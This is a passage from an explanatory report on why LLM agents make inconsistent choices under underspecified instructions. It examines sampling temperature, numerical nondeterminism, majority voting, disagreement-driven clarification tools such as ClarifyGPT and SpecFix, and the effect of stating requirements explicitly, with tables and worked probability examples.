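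The m-value is only as reliable as the set of analyses it is computed from. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's market study used the same type of trend regression, while 58% of the human teams in the earlier study it was modeled on used an approach based on relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to choose the same method, but shared habits can also make a result look more robust than it is.

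The runs also need to be independent. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports and asked for a revision. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and of those that had counted shares, 68% switched to dollars. Where agents did converge on one measure, they seemed to be copying the examples. Before that, written reviews from other agents had led 42% of the agents to change a measure but had barely changed the range of estimates.

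Mistakes should be analyzed separately from differences in analytic choices. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested two agents on shared neuroscience datasets and found that the results of over 20% of subtasks changed by at least one grade between repeated runs. About 5% changed by three grades, from a match with the reference to an incorrect result. This variation shows how reliable the agents are, but including the incorrect results in a range of estimates would exaggerate the uncertainty about the scientific question.

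Some requests have one intended meaning even though the wording allows several. If someone asks how trading volume changed and means dollars, they learn little from the runs that counted shares, except that they should have specified the unit.

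## Does lowering the sampling temperature make the choices consistent?

Lowering the sampling temperature makes an agent repeat its most probable choices more often. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because rounding errors and changing tool results can still lead two runs to different choices. A lower temperature also doesn't bring the repeated choice closer to what the requester wanted, and it can make a wrong choice harder to notice.

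### How temperature changes a close choice

At each step, a language model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A temperature below 1 widens the differences between scores, so probability moves to the tokens that already had the highest scores. With only two options, raising the ratio of their probabilities at temperature 1 to the power 1/T gives their ratio at temperature T.

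Suppose the log-file agent is about to write either "delete" or "archive", with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the ratio between them rises to (0.55/0.45)⁵ ≈ 2.73, so the probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token instead, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in agents. In this example, the agent would then write "delete" every time.

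How much a low temperature helps depends on how close the choice is.

| Probability of the leading option at temperature 1 | Its probability at 0.2 | Two runs differ at 1 | Two runs differ at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 50% | 39% |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 42% | 3% |
| 0.90 | over 0.999 | 18% | under 0.01% |

Temperature doesn't change the model's scores. At temperature zero, the scores for "delete" and "archive" are still almost equal, but comparing runs no longer reveals this.

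A low temperature can also stop an agent from asking questions. Hydari and Iqbal work through an invented customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Looking up the order has the highest score. The agent asks for clarification 14% of the time at temperature 1, 4% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero. (If asking had the highest score, the agent would ask every time.)

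Temperature acts on single tokens, but an agent can express the same choice in many ways. For example, at temperature 1, an agent might delete the files in 60% of runs and archive them in the other 40%. If the deletion command begins with one of three first tokens, each with a probability of 20%, and the archive command always begins with the same token, then the agent will archive the files every time at temperature zero, because that token has the highest probability. The choice an agent repeats at temperature zero may therefore not be the one it makes most often at temperature 1.

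Some models don't let users set the temperature. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* left OpenAI's o1 out of its overall results because this reasoning model has no temperature setting. It is worth checking the provider's documentation before relying on the setting with a newer reasoning model.

### Why runs still differ at temperature zero

Rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model chooses, and these errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

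In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab said that nearly all language model services give varying answers mainly because the batch size changes with the number of requests on a server. Willison (2025), who quotes the company's post on his blog, notes that the company also released code that removes the dependence on batch size, and used the code to run the open model Qwen3-8B deterministically.

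*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Choices presumably varied less, since different text can express the same choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, which make the software repeat the same random draws. Across thousands of responses, differences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions. But a few changed tokens can matter a great deal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

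Rounding matters most when no option is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes. Numerical noise had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula predicts this pattern. With two options at temperature 1, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99.

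An underspecified instruction is likely to produce probabilities in this middle range, since it supports more than one continuation. Rounding may therefore affect underspecified instructions more than complete ones, although none of these studies compares the two. At temperature zero, rounding error changes the chosen token only if it reverses the order of the top two, so a near-tie is more at risk than a split of 0.55 to 0.45.

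### Small differences in long runs

Agents are especially exposed to these effects because they make many requests in a row. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole transcript so far. To save time, servers commonly use prefix caching, which stores and reuses the computations for text they have already processed. This reuse can change the order of the additions, just as batching can.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured run-to-run consistency on 80 tool-use tasks at temperature zero, with requests sent one at a time to rule out differences caused by batching. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and reported probability across all ten configurations. The researchers then compared runs that reused cached results with runs that recomputed everything. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the two diverged on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and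 on 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits. Compression made near-ties between tokens only slightly more common, so most of the increase came from larger numerical errors.

The tasks took about ten requests on average. If every request is equally likely to diverge, a rate of 37.4% per task corresponds to about 5% per request, and a 50-request task would diverge about 90% of the time. Some of the diverging runs would presumably still make the same choices in different words. In the researchers' tests on single-turn mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

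This variation comes from data that earlier requests have left on the server, not from random sampling. When the researchers restored that data to the same state before each run, the output was identical every time. Users can't normally see or control this data, so the variation looks random to them.

Tool results can also change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, timeouts and the time of day among the causes. For example, a customer-support agent may look up the same order in two runs, and the order may ship between them. Developers can replay recorded tool results during a test, but an agent in real use has to work with whatever its tools return.

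### More consistent mistakes at low temperatures

A lower temperature can make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini write ten programs for each programming exercise at four temperatures. The table shows how often detrimental collapse occurred, in which all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong.

| Temperature | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
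|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

These results appear to be for the original exercises. At 0.8, the temperature used in the main experiments, the MBPP rate is 11.1%, while the same model's rate on the deliberately vague versions was between 23% and 50%. Temperature could have a larger or smaller effect on vague instructions than on the original ones.

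Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the number of consistently wrong exercises from about 57 to 39 of 378 on MBPP, and from about 70 to 55 of 182 on LiveCodeBench. An exercise stops counting as consistently wrong once one of its ten programs behaves differently, even if that program is also wrong, so the other exercises may still have had no correct programs. The higher temperature did make more of the mistakes detectable, because a developer comparing the ten programs would see that they disagreed. Most of the consistent mistakes remained at temperature 1.0, so a low temperature can't have been their main cause.

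Developers who lower the temperature to make their tests repeatable may therefore miss gaps in their instructions. Suppose a single token decides whether the log-file agent deletes or archives, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1. The agent would make the same choice in all ten of ten test runs only 3% of the time at temperature 1, but 87% at 0.2. A developer who tested at 0.2 would probably conclude that the instruction was clear.

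### Requirements revealed one at a time

Users often supply missing requirements later in a conversation, so the model can correct its early guesses. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models do this. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including short programs, database queries and school mathematics, into pieces. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, began with a general request and revealed at most one more piece per turn. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times this way and ten times with everything in the first message, all at temperature 1.

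For each instruction, Laban and colleagues measured unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores. When the requirements arrived piece by piece, unreliability rose by 112% on average, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The 90th-percentile score fell by only about 16%, so the models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the change.

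The researchers then varied the temperature for two models from 2024, using 40 instructions and 20 runs per condition. They set the simulated user's temperature to zero. The table shows unreliability in points.

| Model | Instruction | Temperature 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | complete | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | in pieces | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | complete | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
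| GPT-4o-mini | in pieces | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |

With complete instructions, lowering the temperature to zero removed most of GPT-4o's unreliability and more than half of GPT-4o-mini's. When the instructions came in pieces, it removed only about a fifth. When the simulated user's temperature was higher, GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, but GPT-4o-mini became slightly or clearly less reliable, depending on the setting. These tasks are graded pass or fail, so an unreliability of 30 means that on roughly 30% of the instructions, the model passed more than a tenth of its runs and also failed more than a tenth.

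Laban and colleagues attribute the remaining unreliability to small differences that grow over the conversation. A changed word in an early reply can change what the user says next, and so the rest of the conversation. Part of the variation may therefore come from the simulated user, which is also a language model and can vary even at temperature zero.

Early assumptions make the problem worse. Models often attempt a complete answer before they have the information they need, and then build on that answer instead of discarding it. In one conversation, the user asked for the total calories in "Andrew's pastries" without saying what they were. Llama 3.1 8B assumed four kinds, including a chocolate croissant. The user then explained that Andrew had made cinnamon rolls and blueberry muffins, but the model kept revising its calculations for the invented pastries. Its final answer was 45,000 calories,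 which counted only the muffins, when the correct total was 85,000.

The timing of the first complete answer fits this explanation. On the programming and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may wait more often on easier tasks. But answers also grew longer from one attempt to the next, as they would if models kept material based on old assumptions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

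A translation task gives some further support. Both tested models translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. New sentences rarely require changes to the earlier translation, so an early attempt does little harm, whereas in the other tasks a new requirement can change the whole answer.

An agent working alone on a long task has a similar problem, since each step builds on its earlier assumptions. The problem may be worse if the user never mentions the missing requirement. At best, setting the temperature to zero would make the agent start from the same assumption each time.

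### Wrong choices and reworded requests

A low temperature is useful when the requester has already checked the agent's usual choice and wants it repeated. It hurts a requester who wants the less probable option. Suppose the agent's probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.55 for deleting the log files and 0.45 for archiving them, and the administrator wants them archived. The agent archives them in 45% of runs at temperature 1, in 27% at temperature 0.2 and never at temperature 0.

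A low temperature also doesn't keep the choice fixed when the wording changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* found that outputs varied markedly more when the researchers altered the input. Under the softmax formula, a low temperature can even magnify the effect of a small change. Suppose that replacing "clean up" with "tidy up" lowers the probability of deletion from 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature 1, the administrator would need hundreds of runs to detect the difference reliably. At temperature 0, the agent would always delete the files when she writes "clean up" and always archive them when she writes "tidy up".

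## Does voting across runs help, and does agreement mean the choice is right?

Another way to deal with inconsistency is to run the agent several times and keep the most common result. Voting makes the agent more consistent, and it improves accuracy on questions with one right answer, as long as the mistakes don't concentrate on a single wrong answer. When an instruction leaves something out, however, the vote returns the model's most common assumption, which may not match what the user meant. Disagreement between runs can also serve as a warning, since it often means that something is unclear or wrong. Agreement is less informative, since runs that agree on how to read a vague instruction are often wrong.

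### Why a vote works when there is one right answer

The method called self-consistency draws several samples from a model and keeps the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, for problems such as school mathematics, which the model solves by writing out intermediate steps. The chosen answer is

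â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The formula counts how many samples end in each answer and ignores the steps that led there.

One of the paper's examples asks how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B always picked its most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions both reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Correct solutions have to end in the same number, but wrong ones can end in many different numbers, so they are less likely to match.

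On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting only helps if the samples vary. Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM at a temperature of 0.7, and in their tests on a smaller model, voting was less accurate with a search method that produced more similar solutions. Voting therefore can't usefully be combined with lowering the temperature to zero, because a vote over identical runs changes nothing.

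*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains when a majority vote can be trusted. If each independent sample is right more than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be right once there are enough samples. The vote can succeed even when each sample is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. With 14 wrong answers that each appear 5% of the time, 40 samples would contain about twelve correct answers and two of each wrong one. But if 40% of samples make the same mistake, adding more samples makes the vote more certain to select that mistake.

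A vote also needs answers that software can compare. Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, though they suggest extending it to open-ended text if there is a good way to judge whether two answers agree. When the answers are programs, researchers can run them on the same inputs and group them by output. Richter and Papadakis list several systems that choose a program this way, including AlphaCode, which picks its candidates from the largest groups.

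### What a vote returns at a gap

At a gap, an instruction allows several choices, and a vote finds the one the model makes most often. Suppose an agent makes one of two choices in 60% of runs and the other in 40%. A vote of 11 runs returns the more common choice when at least six runs make it:

Σⱼ C(11, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹¹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.75, summed over j = 6 to 11.

The table shows what happens with votes of other sizes.

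| Runs in the vote | Vote returns the 60% choice | Two separate votes differ | Vote returns the 40% choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 46% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% | 2% |

Voting makes the agent more consistent, but it takes many runs when the choice is close. Two 11-run votes on a close choice still differ more than a third of the time, even though each uses eleven times as much compute as a single run. Voting also makes the less common choice even rarer, which is worse for users who want it. In the log-file example, 30% of single runs archive the files, but an 11-run vote on the method would archive them only 8% of the time.

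Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) give an example of a wrong majority in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*. A programming exercise included the instruction "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". An example in the exercise showed that the program should swap the case of every letter and then replace the vowels. In 90% of its samples, DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless wrote programs that swapped the case of only the consonants. The other 10% were right, but a vote of any reasonable size would almost always have discarded them.

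Voting on several gaps separately can cause a further problem, because the winning choices may form a combination that no run made. Take three runs on the log-file request:

| Run | Method | Age limit | Backup first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete | 30 days | yes |
| 2 | delete | 90 days | no |
| 3 | archive | 30 days | no |

Each of the three runs took one precaution, either a backup, a longer age limit or an archive. Two runs deleted files, two used a 30-day limit and two made no backup, so voting on each choice separately would result in deleting everything older than 30 days without a backup. Voting on whole combinations avoids this, but it would produce no winner here because all three combinations differ. It needs more runs because the same combination rarely recurs.

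### Voting with agents that take actions

Voting across an agent's runs requires a separate copy of the environment for each run, as a consistency test does. Without copies, an agent that runs 40 times may send 40 emails, a problem that doesn't arise when a model answers a mathematics problem repeatedly. After the vote, someone has to apply the winning result to the original environment. This is fairly easy for a folder of files, but much harder for a payment system or another company's database.

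An agent could instead write several plans and carry out only the one that wins a vote. But a plan may leave out choices that come up only after the agent has looked at the files, and voting on plans would not settle those.

Mehta's question-answering agent could only search and read, so repeated runs did no harm. He sampled subsets of the ten runs for each question and calculated how accurate a vote would have been. He also tried having the agent answer only when three runs gave the same answer.

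| Model | One run | Vote of three | Vote of ten | Accuracy when three runs agree | Questions on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting across three runs added at most two points. Mehta contrasts this with the 5 to 17 points that self-consistency added for single answers, and he attributes the difference to early wrong searches, which misdirect an agent's later steps. If most runs begin with the same wrong search, they reach the same wrong answer.

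This explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the larger gains came from votes over 40 samples and from older models with more room to improve. Wang and colleagues also tested PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, the source of Mehta's questions, without letting it search. Voting over 40 samples added 4.9 points to its accuracy, close to the 4.4 points Llama gained with ten. The type of question may therefore explain as much of the difference as the use of an agent does.

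Answering only when three runs agreed worked better, raising accuracy by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. But it left 35% to 46% of questions for someone else to answer. About one in eight unanimous answers was still marked wrong, and for Gemini it was more than one in four.

### Using disagreement to find the gap

Disagreement between runs may be a sign of gaps in the instructions as well as wrong answers. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *ClarifyGPT*, a system for writing programs. In one of their examples, the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify the order. If some sampled programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, comparing them reveals the gap and suggests a question to ask.

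The basic loop has five steps:

1. The model writes several programs for the same description.
2. Software runs the programs on shared test inputs and groups them by output.
3. If there is more than one group, the model compares programs from different groups and writes a question about the difference.
4. The user answers, and the model adds the answer to the description.
5. The process repeats until all the new programs behave alike, and the user receives one of them.

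ClarifyGPT checks for disagreement once, asks its questions and then writes the final program. When ten people used it with GPT-4 on a version of the MBPP exercises, the share of correct programs rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%. Nobody had made these exercises vague on purpose, so the method evidently helped with vagueness already present in standard benchmarks.

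Mu and colleagues observe that clear descriptions usually lead to programs that behave alike, while unclear ones are likely to lead to programs that behave differently. ClarifyGPT applies this in reverse and treats a description as clear whenever the programs agree. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the description is clear, because a model can read an unclear description the same way every time, and ClarifyGPT will then ask nothing.

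SpecFix, built by Jia and colleagues, uses disagreement without involving a user. It samples and groups programs, chooses a behaviour to favour, and has a model make a small change to the description so that later programs follow it. If the description contains input-output examples, SpecFix favours the largest group that satisfies all of them. In the exercise about swapping letter case, it chose the 10% of samples that fitted the example over the 90% that didn't. SpecFix then added the word "Additionally" to show that the second operation followed the first, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a correct program every time.

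In tests with three models, SpecFix changed 23.93% of the descriptions and raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points. The unchanged descriptions presumably contributed nothing to this gain, so the share for the changed ones must have risen by about 18 points on average (4.3/0.2393). Descriptions rewritten with one model also helped other models, which suggests that the changes made the text clearer rather than suiting only that model.

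The examples also let SpecFix catch mistakes that every sample shares. One exercise was to write a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. The example showed the first meaning, but all 20 programs that Jia and colleagues sampled from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. ClarifyGPT would have found no disagreement, so it would not have asked a clarifying question. Because all 20 programs failed the example, SpecFix repaired one of them and rewrote the description to match the repaired program.

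The example was independent evidence of what the requester wanted, which agreement between programs could not have provided. When a description has no examples, SpecFix can only make the model's most likely interpretation more likely, in effect writing the result of a vote into the instruction. The rewritten instruction does at least state the assumption, so a user who reads it can object.

### When every sample makes the same wrong choice

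Richter and Papadakis tested how often runs agree on a wrong choice. In their clearest case, the mixed-list exercise MBPP/294, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, but the tests accept only the largest whole number. The wording also allows a third reading, in which the answer is the text that comes last in alphabetical order.

For the list ["a", 3, 8.5, 5], a vote would choose 8.5 unanimously, but the tests require 5. ClarifyGPT's check would put all the programs in one group and classify the description as clear. Better test inputs wouldn't help, because programs that all behave the same way give the same output for every input.

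MBPP/294 comes from the original benchmark, which researchers generally treat as well specified. Richter and Papadakis list 11 other original exercises with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. They found detrimental collapse, in which all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong, on 10% to 11% of the original MBPP exercises (10% to 16% in another passage of the paper). On the deliberately vague versions, the rate was 23% to 55%, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness.

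Their figures for GPT-4.1-mini also show how much agreement was worth on the vague exercises.

| Vague exercises | All ten programs agree | All ten agree and are wrong | Share of unanimous results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, requirement missing | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
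| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

A unanimous result was about as likely to be wrong as right on ambiguous MBPP exercises, but it was usually right on vague HumanEval exercises, which include examples of the intended behaviour. The contradictory exercises are a harsh test because a program can't satisfy both conflicting requirements and passes only if it follows the one the tests check.

Some of these errors don't come from gaps in the problem description. Detrimental collapse occurred 18% to 32% of the time on the original LiveCodeBench problems, and making the descriptions vague barely changed the rate. These are difficult competition problems, so a model can understand what a problem requires and still make the same mistake in every solution.

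More samples help to some extent. On the original MBPP exercises, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse fell from 19.6% with five programs to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 52.2% to 32.4% and then 26.4%. Going from ten programs to 25 requires generating two and a half times as many, but most of the collapses that occurred with ten remained.

### What happens when the model asks questions

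Richter and Papadakis ran the full loop with GPT-4.1-mini to test whether clarification would solve the problem. Another language model played the user and answered questions based on the intended program. The loop continued until all the sampled programs for an exercise behaved alike, up to a maximum of nine rounds.

| Vague exercises | Correct before questions | Correct after questions | Correct with the original description |
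|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, requirement missing | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Asking questions clearly helped on the ambiguous exercises, where the first round raised the share of correct programs to 46.8%. But the final share was still 24.5 points below the result with the original descriptions. The questions therefore reversed less than two fifths of the drop caused by the vague wording, compared with about nine tenths on HumanEval.

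Part of the shortfall comes from the 23.0% of ambiguous exercises on which the first ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour. The loop then ended before the model had asked the user anything. Richter and Papadakis point out that a more helpful user couldn't have changed this.

By the end of the loop, 48.7% of the ambiguous exercises had a wrong answer. The model had asked no questions in 47% of these cases (23.0/48.7) and at least one in the rest. Asking didn't prevent those errors because the questions concern only the points on which the sampled programs differ. For MBPP/294, suppose one program returned nothing for an empty list and another reported an error. The model would ask what to do with an empty list, and the user's answer would bring the programs into agreement, but all of them would still return 8.5 when the tests required 5.

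Jia and colleagues found a similar problem when they adapted ClarifyGPT to answer its own questions from the examples in a description. For the exercise about swapping letter case, the model asked five questions. Four were unrelated to the different ways it had read the text, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. None of the programs it wrote afterwards were correct. A real user might have given a useful answer to the fifth question, but would still have had to deal with the other four.

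The loop also removes the disagreement it relies on as a warning. It stops only when the programs agree, so every exercise ends in agreement, whether the answer is right or wrong. LiveCodeBench is the most extreme case. Before the questions, the programs disagreed on 46.7% of the vague problems, which could have warned a developer to be careful. Afterward they disagreed on none, but the share of correct programs had risen by only 1.2 points. The answer was wrong on 73.6% of the problems, and a developer who saw only the final programs would have had no sign of it.

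These results depend on artificial gaps and a simulated user. A real user might volunteer the missing requirement when asked about something else, or might not know the answer to a detailed question. The exercises are also single Python functions with hidden tests, so the rates may not apply to an agent working on a large project.

### Does agreement mean that an agent is right?

The most detailed evidence on multi-step agents comes from Mehta's HotpotQA study. He called a question consistent for a model if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on consistent questions and 41% to 65% of the time on inconsistent ones.

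Consistency across runs also predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence. Mehta scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing scores 0.5. For three models on 100 questions, consistency across five runs scored 0.65 to 0.74, while the confidence the models reported after each run scored 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. However, a score of 0.65 still leaves many failures undetected.

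Consistency and correctness are correlated partly because easy questions produce both consistent runs and right answers. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation weakened for GPT-5 and Llama and fell to 0.01 for Claude. He attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which left little variation to explain. Even so, Claude's consistency mainly indicated that a question was easy.

The relationship seems to reverse on the hardest questions. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the four models' average accuracy on them was below 40%. Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on these questions, and in 52 of those cases (85%) the most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but in a slightly different form, which leaves roughly 36 real errors among the 61 cases.

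That figure needs care because Mehta chose the hard questions by how often the models got them wrong, which partly guarantees a high error rate. When he rescored the answers with a more lenient measure, consistent cases were right more often than inconsistent ones for all four models, by 9 to 16 points. Consistency was therefore still a slightly favourable sign on hard questions, but far too weak to rely on, since an agent that took nearly the same route every time was wrong more often than right.

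Comparing runs misses a larger share of errors when a model is more consistent. Mehta found that 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's, though Claude made fewer errors overall. This also explains why Llama gained the most from voting, since its wrong runs more often had right ones to outvote them.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Mehta ran the same models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. The number of steps varied least for Claude, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. The models' general level of consistency therefore seems to carry over from one kind of task to another.

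The evidence that more consistent models succeed more often on these tasks is much weaker. Mehta reports success rates for only ten of the tasks, all from the astronomy library astropy. Claude succeeded in 58% of runs, GPT-5 in 32% and Llama in 4%. The models rank in the same order on consistency, but if consistency were unrelated to success, the two rankings would still match one time in six. Ten tasks with five runs each also provide less information than 50 separate tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

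A steady number of steps across runs also does not show that an agent understood the problem. A coding agent can misread a bug report in the same way on all five runs and submit five similar patches that all fail. Tests of the intended behaviour would reveal the mistake, but comparing the patches would not.

### Why disagreement tells more than agreement

Disagreement between runs is evidence of a gap in the instruction or an error, but it doesn't show which. On Mehta's factual questions, a system that asked for clarification whenever runs disagreed would often bother users about facts they had expected the agent to find. The most common answer can still be right when runs disagree. Going by the figures for Claude, a vote of three runs was wrong about 12% of the time when the runs agreed and 27% of the time when they didn't.

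Agreement is only weak evidence that there is no gap and no error. Suppose half of all requests have a gap. On requests with a gap, ten runs disagree 40% of the time, which was Claude's rate on the ambiguous MBPP exercises, and on clear requests they disagree 10% of the time, a rate chosen for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a gap after the runs disagree is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%.

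After they agree, it is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

Disagreement between runs raises the probability that a request has a gap from 50% to 80%, while agreement lowers it only to 40%. Agreement would be more reassuring only if the runs disagreed on nearly every request that has a gap.

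## Do more explicit instructions make the choices consistent?

Explicit instructions make an agent's choices more consistent when they directly settle what was left unspecified. One written rule can lead the agent to make the same choice in nearly every run, but models follow each rule less reliably as the list of rules grows. Telling an agent to ask about gaps in its instructions leads to more correct results, although the agent has to notice the gap first. Making a model separate facts from assumptions has so far made its answers read more alike without making its decisions more consistent.

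### Stating the missing requirement

The simplest way to fix an underspecified instruction is to state the missing requirement. If the administrator writes "delete log files older than 90 days", the agent has no reason to choose 30. Yang and colleagues found that omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. When a requirement was the only one stated, models met it 98.7% of the time.

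At that rate, two runs would differ on the requirement at most about 3% of the time. Stating one requirement therefore makes outputs more correct and more consistent on that point. They can still differ on everything else. For example, two itineraries that both mention visas may recommend different cities.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of stating more requirements, using prompts that contained 1, 5, 10 or 19. With 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of the requirements on average. Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%, which was 19 percentage points below its rate with a single requirement. At these rates, two runs could differ on a given requirement up to 26% of the time for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama. The chance of meeting every requirement falls much faster. If failures were independent, an output would meet all 19 requirements 78% of the time at a rate of 98.7% each, but only 5% of the time at 85.0%.

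Some of the loss comes from conflicting requirements, as when a request for an easily skimmed product description clashes with other formatting rules. But models also neglected requirements that didn't obviously conflict with others. In the long prompts, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, and Llama's rate of mentioning transport options fell by 63.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. A developer who adds a nineteenth requirement can therefore cause a model to neglect an earlier one it used to follow. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists, though the study can't show how long.

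If stating every requirement fails, the developer has to choose which ones to state and how. Yang and colleagues built two automatic methods for doing this and tested them on Llama's 19-requirement prompts. One rewrites the prompt using feedback on each requirement, and it raised average accuracy by 5.8 points. The other searches for the best subset of requirements to state, and it gained 3.8 points with about 43% fewer tokens. The paper's main reported gain of 4.8% is the average of the two.

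The second method left out more than half of the requirements, including 77% of those about format, which models often follow without being told. Developers seem to be worse at choosing which requirements to leave out. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts, even when the prompt omitted them.

These gains are modest. Llama's average accuracy rose from 79.7% to between 83% and 86%, and on the travel task neither method gained a full point. Both methods need an automatic check for every requirement, so they can help a developer who already has a list of requirements but can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. They also treat all requirements as equally important, so forgetting a visa reminder counts the same as forgetting an opening summary.

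### Telling the agent to ask

If an agent can ask questions, the requester might not have to foresee every gap. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool called ask_user, which sends a question to a simulated user, a language model that had the complete instruction. The simulated user answered questions about the removed information and told the agent to use its own judgment on anything else.

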